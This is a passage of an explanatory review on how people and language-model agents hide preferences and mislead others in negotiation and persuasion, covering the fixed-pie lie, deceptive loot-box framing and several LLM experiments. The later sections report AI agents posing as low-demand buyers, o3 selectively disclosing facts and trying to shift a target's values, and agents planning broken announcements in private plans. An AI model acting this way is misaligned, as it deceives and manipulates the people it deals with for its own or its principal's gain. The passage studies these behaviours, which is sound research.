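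If both are honest, they can each get $20. She takes two apples, and he takes the third apple and all the oranges. But if she says that she likes every fruit as much as he does, the whole basket seems to be worth $30 to each of them. She then offers him the three oranges and keeps the apples. He gets $15, which looks like an equal share, and she gets $30. He thinks she made a fair concession by giving up the oranges, which she never wanted.

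The liar in this example has found out what the other person wants and claims to want the same. Gratch and colleagues call this the "fixed-pie lie". Negotiators often assume that their interests are completely opposed, so the lie confirms what the victim already believes. When the liar knows how the victim ranks the items and all items can be divided in the same way, copying that ranking is the best available lie. If two sides rank five items in opposite order, and each scores them from 5 points for the favourite down to 1 for the least favourite, each side gets 10.5 points when both are honest. With the lie, the liar gets 12.75 points and the victim gets 7.5.

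The liar usually has to find out the victim's preferences first. People expect an answer in return when they reveal something about themselves, and an early lie can backfire. A negotiator who dislikes apples but pretends to love them, and then learns that the other side dislikes them too, has to accept the apples or admit to lying. In simulations where the agent didn't know the preferences in advance, lying did better than honesty after only a few questions. It did worse at some later points, and the fixed-pie lie did best once the agent knew everything.

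Gratch and colleagues then tested whether people would fall for it. They asked 75 people online to read a negotiation over fruit, imagine taking part, and decide whether to accept the other side's offer. The offer was the same in every version, but the other side's statements about its own preferences differed.

| What the other side said about its preferences | Accepted | Fairness rating (out of 5) |
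|---|---|---|
| Claimed the same preferences as the participant | 88% | 3.73 |
| Stated its real preferences | 58% | 2.81 |
| Nothing | 56% | 3.04 |

Participants accepted the liar's offer about one and a half times as often as the same offer from somebody honest, and they rated the liar as no less trustworthy. The result also shows that beliefs about preferences matter, because all the participants would have received the same fruit. Those who knew what the other side wanted could see that it was keeping most of the benefit.

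The "honest" negotiator in this experiment told the truth about her preferences but made a greedy offer. No negotiator told the truth and then offered a fair division, so the experiment doesn't show that lying beats honest dealing in general. The participants also only imagined the negotiation, and none of them had to choose whether to lie.

The experiment therefore provides evidence that people are vulnerable to this lie, but little evidence about whether they would think of it. Telling the lie takes very little theory of mind, because the liar just says "me too" whenever the other side says that it prefers apples to oranges. Gratch and colleagues reasoned about the victim's beliefs when they designed the rule, much as the designers of the agent Alice did when they rewarded her for hiding her goal.

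A suspicious negotiator can test a claim without working out what the other side is thinking. Gratch and colleagues suggest offering the reverse of the proposed deal. If the woman really liked all the fruit equally, she would be just as happy with the three oranges as with the three apples, so a refusal would show that something was wrong with her story.

### Sellers who choose what to show

*Deceptively Framed Lotteries in Consumer Markets* (Dertwinkel-Kalt, Normann and colleagues, 2025) reports a lottery experiment in which sellers mislead buyers about the product. It is still useful here because the experimenters asked sellers what they thought buyers would believe. They recruited 802 people in the United Kingdom, half as sellers and half as buyers. The experiment imitates loot boxes, which are packages of random items that players buy in video games.

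Each lottery had a 1% chance of paying a jackpot of 100 to 180 coins and otherwise paid 10 coins or nothing. It was worth about 4.3 coins on average. Some sellers could merge the odds, so that a buyer saw, for example, a 30% chance of "either 10 coins or 120 coins". Others could add the five best results from 400 random draws. A third group could do either or both, and a fourth had to show the plain odds.

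Nobody had to say anything false, and buyers knew how the sample had been chosen. They could have worked out that 400 draws from such a lottery contain four jackpots on average, so seeing several jackpots among the best five results reveals almost nothing about the odds. The house buyer uses the same method when she comments only on the features she dislikes.

About 77% of choices by sellers who could add a sample used one, and 79% of choices by those who could merge the odds did so. When both were available, 91% of choices used at least one, and using both was the most popular option. Buyers reacted strongly:

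| What the buyer saw | Most she would pay (coins) | Her estimate of the chance of a jackpot |
|---|---|---|
| Plain odds | 12.7 | 4.9% |
| Plain odds and the selected draws | 16.3 | 9.4% |
| Merged odds | 20.0 | 18.6% |
| Merged odds and the selected draws | 23.1 | 21.2% |

Even buyers who saw the correct figure of 1% estimated nearly 5% on average. The estimate for merged odds is a little more than half the merged probability, which averaged about 30%. Splitting the probability equally between the two prizes would be reasonable if the odds had been merged for no particular reason. But buyers knew that a seller with money at stake had chosen the presentation, and most don't seem to have asked why he would hide good odds.

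The sellers seem more sophisticated, because they anticipated that these presentations would inflate buyers' beliefs. Sellers who could use only plain odds thought buyers would put the chance of a jackpot at 6.6%, while sellers with other options thought buyers would put it at 15% to 18%. Sellers who expected buyers to be more optimistic also charged more. When Dertwinkel-Kalt and colleagues control for these expectations, the increase in price shrinks by about half in the two groups that could add a sample. This is some of the clearest evidence that people use beliefs about others' beliefs when they set prices, although it is correlational.

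Sellers mostly anticipated the direction of buyers' responses but misjudged their size. They raised their average price from 24 coins to 34 when they could add a sample, but only to 27 when they could merge the odds, an increase that was not statistically significant. Yet buyers' estimates responded much more to merged odds than to the sample. Average asking prices were also well above what the average buyer would pay.

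The comparison between sellers and buyers is also not quite fair. Sellers had to choose a presentation, which prompted them to think about its effect. Buyers only stated the most they would pay, under the Becker, DeGroot and Marschak procedure, so they had no reason to disguise their tastes and no opportunity to show that they could. They might have been just as shrewd in the seller's role, so the difference probably reflects what each role requires more than who has the better theory of mind.

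The sellers made all five decisions without feedback, so, like the strategists in the bargaining game, they couldn't have learned the trick during the experiment. But anyone who has come across a loot box or an advertisement featuring a lottery winner has seen it before, so a seller may copy a familiar sales technique and think about the buyer's beliefs only when an experimenter asks about them.

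### Bargaining habits that outlast their usefulness

If a buyer hides her preferences because she has predicted the seller's response, she should stop when hiding them no longer helps her, as the level 1 fruit buyer would.

*Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining* reports persistent "bid shading", in which buyers offer less than an item is worth to them and sellers ask for more than the minimum they would accept. Shading makes sense in ordinary bargaining, but the paper finds that people continue even when it is a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy would never do worse and would sometimes do better.

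It also describes earlier experiments with a bonus meant to encourage agreement. The bonus led to more agreements, but far fewer than theory predicted. The earlier researchers concluded that, at least in the short term, people's inclination to misstate their values was too strong for a bonus to overcome at a reasonable cost.

Habit explains this better than a careful model of the other side does. Someone who has learned from many purchases not to reveal the most she would pay may follow that rule in a game where honesty would serve her better. A person could also over-mentalise, misapplying theory of mind by suspecting that the experimenter or the other player will find some way to exploit an honest answer. Researchers could separate the two explanations by telling people how the other side will use their answers and checking whether they understood. If people who understood the rules still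 misstated their values, habit would be the more likely cause.

People who are used to bargaining won't immediately report their preferences honestly, even under a rule that makes honesty their best strategy.

### Outside the laboratory

In the bargaining game by Bhatt and colleagues, the experimenters set each object's value to the buyer, so they can tell when her suggestion is misleading. A researcher who studies real purchases usually has only the purchases and, like the seller, must infer from behavior how much a buyer values something. For example, a shopper who leaves a website may be hoping for a discount or may have lost interest. Concealment is also harder to detect in sales records when buyers do it well.

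People bargaining online may reveal their limits through how long they take to respond. Cotet, Zhao and Krajbich (2025) study response times on eBay in *Deliberation during online bargaining reveals strategic information*. People take hours longer to accept a bad offer than a good one, and hours longer to reject a good offer than a bad one. A slower refusal therefore suggests that the offer was closer to acceptable.

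A seller who had decided in advance on the lowest price he would accept could compare each offer with it and answer straight away. Cotet and colleagues conclude that people often decide after they see the offer, so their delay reveals something they would prefer to hide. The fruit buyer in the 2023 model by Alon and colleagues avoids this problem because she knows that the seller is watching her walk, and the model depends on the players' actions being fully observable. People on eBay may not realize that the other side can interpret a delay.

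More experienced sellers respond faster and are more willing to accept offers. They may have learned that hesitation gives them away, or they may just have more sales to deal with. This research assumes, sensibly, that sellers want to hide their reservation prices, and the eBay data show that they don't hide them completely.

Concealment by sellers is easier to observe because they do it in public. Dertwinkel-Kalt and colleagues give examples from video games. *Apex Legends* shows the odds of winning only for whole tiers of items, and the odds for a lower tier include the chances of winning rarer items. *Clash Royale* notifies players when a member of their group first wins a valuable item, but doesn't report low-value ones. By 2020, about 60% of the top-grossing games in Apple's and Google's app stores contained loot boxes. China requires game publishers to disclose exact probabilities.

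These examples show what players can and can't see, but not what the designers expected players to believe. A company may have found a profitable display by testing many versions, without anyone thinking about players' beliefs. Some claims go further than the evidence, such as players' suspicion that *EA Sports FC* makes the weaker footballers in each tier more likely, and allegations that sponsored streamers get better odds.

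When prices depend on a customer's past purchases, the seller's behavior is again better documented than the buyer's. Acquisti and Varian's model and Taylor's model both assume that some customers who expect such prices will act to avoid them. The complaints about Amazon's DVD prices in 2000 show that customers object to the practice, but not that anyone had been hiding purchases because of it.

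## Experiments with language models

Researchers can set a language model's private preferences, run the same negotiation hundreds of times and have the model write down a plan before each move, all of which are hard to do with people. This lets them test separately whether language models misstate what they want when doing so benefits them, and whether they do it by modelling the other party.

### Negotiating a supply contract

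In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran an experiment that closely matches the buyer–seller model. One language model plays the buyer, a shop, and another plays the seller, its supplier. Each unit costs the supplier 30 to make, and the shop sells it for 60. Only the buyer knows whether demand is high (about 80 units) or low (about 40), and the seller starts out thinking that both are equally likely. They take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment. If they haven't agreed after ten rounds, both get nothing.

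The fruit buyer could mislead the seller only by walking somewhere inconvenient, but these agents can send a message with every offer. They also write reasoning that the other side doesn't see. The prompts describe the payoffs and the two possible levels of demand, but don't specify which offers to make or how to update beliefs.

In the main part of the experiment, nine language models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba each negotiated against a copy of themselves, for a total of 2,160 negotiations. The most capable were GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3-Max. OpenAI and Google have since released newer flagship models. The experiment did not include any Claude, Llama or Grok models.

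A buyer with high demand has a reason to hide it, because a seller who knows how much profit there is to share can ask for more. Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model that took no part in the negotiations, sorted the buyers' messages into four groups. The figures are average shares of a buyer's turns.

| Buyer's demand | Stated it truthfully | Hinted at it truthfully | Withheld it | Misled the seller |
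|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 27.2% | 21.0% | 47.8% | 4.0% |
| Low | 21.3% | 30.8% | 46.5% | 1.4% |

High-demand buyers misled sellers nearly three times as often as low-demand buyers, but both mostly told the truth or said nothing about demand.

When Haiku also read the private reasoning, it classified 13.8% of high-demand buyers' turns as attempts to pass for a low-demand buyer, compared with the 4.0% of messages it classified as misleading. Most of the posing may therefore have involved small orders or careful silence, though Haiku may have applied different standards to the two tasks. Across both kinds of buyer, the share of turns spent posing as the other kind rose from 4.5% for the weakest group of models to 11.1% for the flagships.

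Buyers who didn't state their demand often revealed it through the size of their orders. When buyers made the opening offer, those with high demand asked for 77.8 units on average and those with low demand asked for 41.6. This isn't necessarily naive, because buyers who go first also reveal their demand immediately in the equilibrium that Liang and Xu use as a benchmark.

### When hiding demand pays

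Posing as a low-demand buyer means ordering less stock, which is expensive for a buyer who could sell more. The loss can be roughly calculated from the experiment's numbers. With the best order for each level of demand, buyer and seller can expect a combined profit of about 2,161 if demand is high and 961 if it is low. A high-demand buyer who orders only 40 units will sell practically all of them, for a combined profit of 1,200.

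Suppose that the seller takes a share $s$ of what he thinks the combined profit is. An honest high-demand buyer keeps the rest of 2,161. One who successfully poses as a low-demand buyer pays the seller only a share of 961, so posing pays when

$$1{,}200 - 961s > 2{,}161(1 - s), \qquad \text{or} \qquad s > 0.8$$

If the seller takes half, honesty earns the buyer about 1,080 and posing earns it 720.

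In the experiment, the seller's share depended mostly on patience. The prompts made a deal worth less to each side with every round, at rates that Liang and Xu varied. When the buyer is very impatient and the seller is patient, the equilibrium gives the seller about 87%, so a buyer would profit from posing as one with low demand. But the language-model sellers took only about 60% in that condition, and less in the others. At those shares, fully imitating a low-demand buyer would have lost money in every condition, so the low rate at which buyers misled sellers is weak evidence of honesty. Milder tactics, such as complaining about thin margins while ordering the full amount, could still have been profitable.

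The buyers' behaviour doesn't follow either version of the incentive. High-demand buyers posed as low-demand ones in 17.8% of turns when both sides were patient and in 9.2% when the buyer was very impatient. Liang and Xu point out that the theory predicts the opposite. When the seller was the impatient side and took only 29% of the profit, buyers still posed in 14.0% of turns. Very impatient buyers may have had less time to bluff, since their negotiations were the shortest. The agents seem to apply the idea that a buyer might want to hide high demand, but not to calculate when hiding it is worthwhile.

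### Prices and profits

High-demand buyers did better than in equilibrium. The sellers' profits below are rough figures calculated from average prices and quantities.

| | High demand: agents | High demand: equilibrium | Low demand: agents | Low demand: equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units ordered | 74.3 | 80 | 41.0 | 39.6 |
| Price per unit | 42.35 | 45.33 | 41.30 | 42.90 |
| Seller's profit | 920 | 1,230 | 460 | 510 |
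| Buyer's share of profit | 56% | 43% | 51% | 47% |

Relative to equilibrium, sellers lost much more against high-demand buyers, who had a reason to hide their demand, than against other buyers. The high-demand buyers also ordered too little, as they would if they were concealing it.

But sellers who add a fixed margin to their costs would produce a similar pattern even if every buyer were honest. The median price was 40 for both kinds of buyer, a third above cost. If buyers placed the best order for their level of demand at that price, high-demand buyers would keep 63% of the profit and low-demand buyers 58%, about the same difference as in the experiment. Liang and Xu describe Qwen3-Max in particular as adding a fixed margin when it sells.

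The buyer's share of the profit depended heavily on which model was selling. In negotiations between copies of the same model, buyers kept 38% of the profit with GPT-5.2, 54% with Gemini-3-Pro and 91% with Qwen3-Max. Qwen3-Max was also a weak seller against the other two flagships, keeping only 27%. Its weakness as a seller therefore explains much of the flagships' high average share as buyers, which can't be attributed to their higher rate of posing.

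Liang and Xu also ran the negotiations without messages, so that agents could exchange only numbers. Buyers' share rose slightly, from 53.5% to 54.8%, when it should have fallen if misleading messages had earned them much. The test is imperfect because sellers couldn't send messages either, and buyers could still mislead them with small orders. The effect also differed between models. Buyers' share rose from 42% to 51% with GPT-5-mini and fell from 54% to 50% with Gemini-3-Pro.

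Liang and Xu also report that in 56.5% of turns by buyers and sellers, an agent appealed to fairness in its message while its private reasoning was purely self-interested. This isn't a rate of deception, because a self-interested buyer can truthfully call an even split fair. Agents hid or understated their expected profit in 14.1% of turns, which is closer to misstating a preference. Liang and Xu treat these figures as exploratory because a language model assigned the labels and people haven't validated them.

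### Choosing which truths to tell

*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tests more directly whether a language model can use another agent's beliefs and preferences. In its game, MindGames, a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three proposals. Each proposal affects three things that the target may like or dislike. The persuader knows all nine effects and the target knows five. The persuader can't make false claims, so it can mislead the target only by choosing which true information to share.

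For example, suppose the proposals concern AI policy and the target likes safety, fast development and public trust. It currently favours proposal C, and the persuader wants it to choose A. The target doesn't know that A speeds up development, that C reduces safety, or that B speeds up development and increases trust. It will switch to A if it learns these facts about A and C, but it will choose B if it also learns those about B. The persuader will therefore fail if it tells the target everything or talks only about A.

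In the original experiment, the target was a program that always chose the best proposal given the information it had. It answered questions truthfully but gave no information unprompted. In half of the games the persuader could see the target's information and preferences, and in the other half it had to ask about them.

It is hard to win by luck, because two of the nine facts are necessary and two others ruin the attempt. A persuader who reveals $n$ facts at random, possibly repeating some, wins with probability

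$$P = \frac{7^n - 2 \cdot 6^n + 5^n}{9^n}$$

This is never more than about 7.5%, which it reaches at six facts.

The 2025 study compared 124 people with several language models, mainly OpenAI's o1-preview (released in September 2024). A follow-up, *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), tested OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) and added human targets. OpenAI has since replaced both models. The table gives the share of games in which the target chose the persuader's proposal.

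| Target | Persuader | Target's knowledge and values hidden | Shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | People | 29% | 22% |
| Program | o1-preview | about 18% | 78% |
| Program | o3 | 6% | 65% |
| People playing a role | People | 34% | 35% |
| People playing a role | o3 | 51% | 66% |
| People with their own views | People | 37% | 54% |
| People with their own views | o3 | 43% | 94% |

(The 18% comes from the reported gap of 11 points between o1-preview and people. The same paper also reports that o1-preview gained 68 points when the target's state was shown, which would imply 10%. Either way, its score wasn't significantly above a 10% threshold.)

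When the target was a program and its state was hidden, people asked an average of 6.1 questions per game and revealed 2.5 facts. They won 29% of games, whereas someone who revealed two or three facts at random would win no more than 5%, so people were choosing facts effectively. o3 asked 4.7 questions but revealed 5.3 facts, and it won 6% of games, about what random disclosure would have achieved. Individual human results varied widely, from people who never won to people who won every game they played.

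o3 did much better than people when it could see the target's state. To win then, it had to work out which facts would make the target switch and which would make it switch to the wrong proposal. The level 1 fruit buyer does the same kind of calculation, and she too is told what she needs to know about the other side. o3 was therefore good at the part of manipulation that the 2023 model describes, and bad at finding out what the other party believes and wants, which the model takes for granted.

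Moore and colleagues suggest instead that people understand mental states as causes of behaviour, while o3 relies on associations, such as the rule that targets favour proposals with effects they like. They also acknowledge other explanations, including poor planning over several steps, limited working memory and a bad fit with an unusually unhelpful target. People's scores only partly fit the first explanation. Someone with a good causal understanding of the target should do well when given all the relevant facts about it, but people given those facts failed in nearly four games out of five. They seem to have had trouble working out the consequences of each disclosure, while o3 had trouble asking the right questions or using the answers.

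### Why people were easier to persuade

Moore and colleagues then replaced the program with people. In one experiment, participants played a target with assigned values and could earn a dollar for choosing the best proposal. In another, they acted on their own views. With the target's state hidden, o3's success rose from 6% to 51% in the first experiment and 43% in the second, even though it now asked an average of only about half a question per game.

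To see what had changed, the researchers calculated how the program would have responded to the same messages. In the role-playing games with hidden states, o3's messages and human persuaders' messages would each have persuaded the program 2% of the time, although the human persuaders' messages persuaded 34% of real targets. So people don't seem to select facts very carefully either when they talk to another person.

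Human targets can make persuasion easier. They volunteer what they care about, for example by asking which option would be best for the environment, so the persuader doesn't have to find out. When two options look equally good, the programmed target keeps its original choice, but a person may go along with the persuader. People may also respond to the number of arguments, or to familiar arguments that o3 learned in training. And they can change their minds about what matters. In one conversation, o3 argued that strict safety controls often hide problems, which is an attempt to change the target's values more than its knowledge.

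These experiments are much smaller than the one with the program. The 94% figure represents 17 of 18 games. About half of all games were excluded from the analysis because the target's initial choice didn't match its assigned or stated values. o3's advantage over human persuaders was statistically significant only when the target's state was shown.

Manipulation requires a loss, and it isn't clear that the persuaded targets suffered one. The game is designed so that a fully informed target would choose something other than the persuader's proposal, so persuasion leaves the target worse off than full information would. In the role-playing experiment, persuaders earned an average bonus of $0.55 and targets earned $0.09. But the persuader's proposal was sometimes better for the target than the target's original choice. Such a target gained compared with its original choice and lost compared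 with a fully informed one. The level 0 seller's regret also depended on the comparison. Loss is harder to judge when targets act on their own views, because a persuader who changes someone's values also changes the standard for judging the loss.

### Whether manipulation needs theory of mind

o3's success with people counts against the claim that an agent needs to model another mind in order to influence it for its own benefit. It persuaded about half of the role-playing targets while barely asking what they knew or wanted.

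The result is weaker than it first appears because people volunteered much of the information o3 hadn't asked for. Once o3 had that information, it may have used it in much the same way as when it was shown the target's state. A language model's training data also contains a vast number of attempts by people to persuade each other. If o3 reuses arguments that have worked before, it benefits from other people's understanding of their audiences and may not need to understand its own.

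This fits the narrower conclusion from the fruit shop, that a model of the other party can substitute for experience with similar people. Experience is enough when the target behaves like most people, but less useful against someone who volunteers nothing and responds only to relevant facts. The persuader then has to find out what that target believes. Moore and colleagues predict that people may outperform models like o3 at persuading more reflective human targets, but they haven't tested this.

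### Answering questions about beliefs and using the answers

Researchers disagree about whether language models have theory of mind partly because they use different tests. Many tests, like the one with the mislabeled popcorn bag, ask the model to read a story and say what a character believes or will do next. Moore and colleagues describe early studies that reported good results on such stories and later studies that found accuracy dropped sharply after small changes to the wording.

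A correct answer can also come from a simple rule. If Sally puts a marble in a basket and somebody moves it while she is away, the rule that people look for things where they last saw them correctly predicts where she will look, without any reference to her beliefs. More recent tests use longer stories, more characters or transcripts of real negotiations, but the language model usually observes the interaction without taking part, so it doesn't have to decide what to ask or deal with the consequences of what it says.

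In MindGames, o3 outperformed people by 43 percentage points when it was given a description of the target's beliefs and values, but did worse than people by 23 points when it wasn't. A benchmark that always provides the description would not reveal this weakness.

The supply negotiations show a similar gap between recognising uncertainty and acting to reduce it. The prompt told sellers that there were two kinds of buyer and that they had to infer from the buyer's behaviour which kind they faced. A seller could make an opening offer that only a high-demand buyer would accept, and learn from the response. Instead, sellers who went first proposed 60.5 units on average, about halfway between what the two kinds of buyer needed.

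A model may have an ability that it fails to use in a test. The MindGames program is an unusual conversation partner, and a language model trained on ordinary conversation may rely on more help than the program gives. Moore and colleagues also had a language model classify the persuaders' questions, which could introduce errors. o3's result in this setting doesn't show that language models in general can't plan around what others believe.

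### Broken promises

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that misstate what they are about to do. All the agents know the payoffs, so they have no preferences to hide. Five agents play ten rounds. In each round, they write private plans, take turns announcing an action, and then choose what to do, which need not match what they announced.

They tested GPT-5.2, Llama-4-Maverick and Claude-Opus-4.6, all of which have newer successors. When all five agents in a group used the same language model, the rate of broken announcements depended heavily on the game:

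| Model | A game with few broken announcements | A game with many |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% (the least effort sets everyone's reward) | 96.7% (splitting a restaurant bill) |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 10.2% (fishing in a shared lake) | 98.6% (going to a bar that may be crowded) |
| Claude-Opus-4.6 | 0% (the least effort sets everyone's reward) | 61.9% (one player must volunteer) |

(The paper's summary gives a range of 0% to 98.6% for "the same model", but the two figures belong to Claude and Llama.)

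The restaurant game shows why a high rate of broken announcements isn't enough to determine who benefits. Five diners split the bill equally. Each gets a payoff of 3 if all order the cheap meal and 2 if all order the expensive one. The reported payoffs imply that, whatever the others order, switching to the expensive meal raises a diner's payoff by 3.8 and lowers every other diner's by 1.2.

In the all-Llama groups, agents announced the expensive meal and ordered the cheap one. Their orders contradicted 98.4% of their announcements, and they earned 2.99 each, nearly the most they could all earn together. GPT-5.2 agents announced the cheap meal, ordered the expensive one, and earned 2 each. Their trust in each other stayed close to 1 on a scale of 1 to 5, so they can't have fooled each other much. By Sobel's definitions, these agents were mostly lying without deceiving.

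In mixed groups, some agents did profit. When one Llama agent announced first and dined with four GPT-5.2 agents, it earned 0.82 per round and they earned 2.37. With four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 and they earned 2.62. These figures are consistent with the majority always ordering the expensive meal, and Llama ordering the cheap one in about 31% of rounds with GPT-5.2 and 52% with Claude. Shi and colleagues explain that Llama acted as though announcements were commitments, while the others treated them as cheap talk.

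The difference appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten, although every agent could see what the others had announced and done. Llama, which took false announcements at face value, lost even more when it announced last, despite having heard everyone else. In that position, its earnings with GPT-5.2 fell to 0.23.

The winners didn't need to understand Llama to profit from its trust, because ordering the expensive meal was their best choice whatever Llama did. An agent with no theory of mind would have exploited Llama in the same way by always announcing the cheap meal and ordering the expensive one. When Claude and GPT-5.2 played together, both kept ordering the expensive meal but soon began to announce it truthfully. Trust rose from about 1.3 to 4, while every agent still earned 2.

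Exploitation also depended on the game. Among the games that Shi and colleagues compare, the gaps reached 2.6 per round in the restaurant game but were at most 0.45 in the others.

### Plans on paper

A broken announcement could be a deliberate lie or the result of a change of mind. Shi and colleagues distinguish the two by checking whether the model's private plan already contained the mismatch between announcement and action. In the games with the most broken announcements, it did more than 90% of the time. But for GPT-5.2 in the volunteering game, the plan contained the mismatch in only 4.5% of broken announcements, so the model usually seems to have changed its mind after hearing the others.

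The procedure may inflate these figures. The prompt includes a question about what agents intend to do, followed by a separate one about what they will announce, which suggests that the answers might differ. The program also shows each agent its plan again before the announcement and before the final choice, so an agent that merely follows the plan it is shown will appear to have planned its lie in advance.

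That repetition also makes the plan more informative than an explanation given afterwards. One of the human bargainers, who said she had been trying to throw off the seller, might have been rationalising. A language model's plan is part of the text from which it produces its next move, so researchers could replace the plan and see whether the action changes. If it does, the written plan guides the action, though this wouldn't show how the model arrived at the plan. Shi and colleagues warn that the plans may not reflect the underlying computation and describe their measure as self-reported.

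Even an accurate plan may show deception without showing manipulation. Llama's agents planned to announce one meal and order another, which counts as premeditated deception in this study, but they harmed nobody when they interacted only with each other. The plan shows that they intended to say something false, but not that they intended to gain at the others' expense.

Written reasoning can also be wrong. In one of the supply negotiations, a buyer offered 2,400 for 40 units and reasoned that this left it a small profit. Its expected revenue was about 2,161, so the deal would have given it an expected loss of about 239. A reader who relied on the reasoning would have misjudged what the buyer was doing for itself, let alone what it was doing to the other side.

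How a model behaves when its incentives change would be better evidence. Suppose a seller commits to a price before a high-demand buyer says anything, and the buyer knows this. If the buyer still claims low demand, it is probably repeating what buyers usually say.
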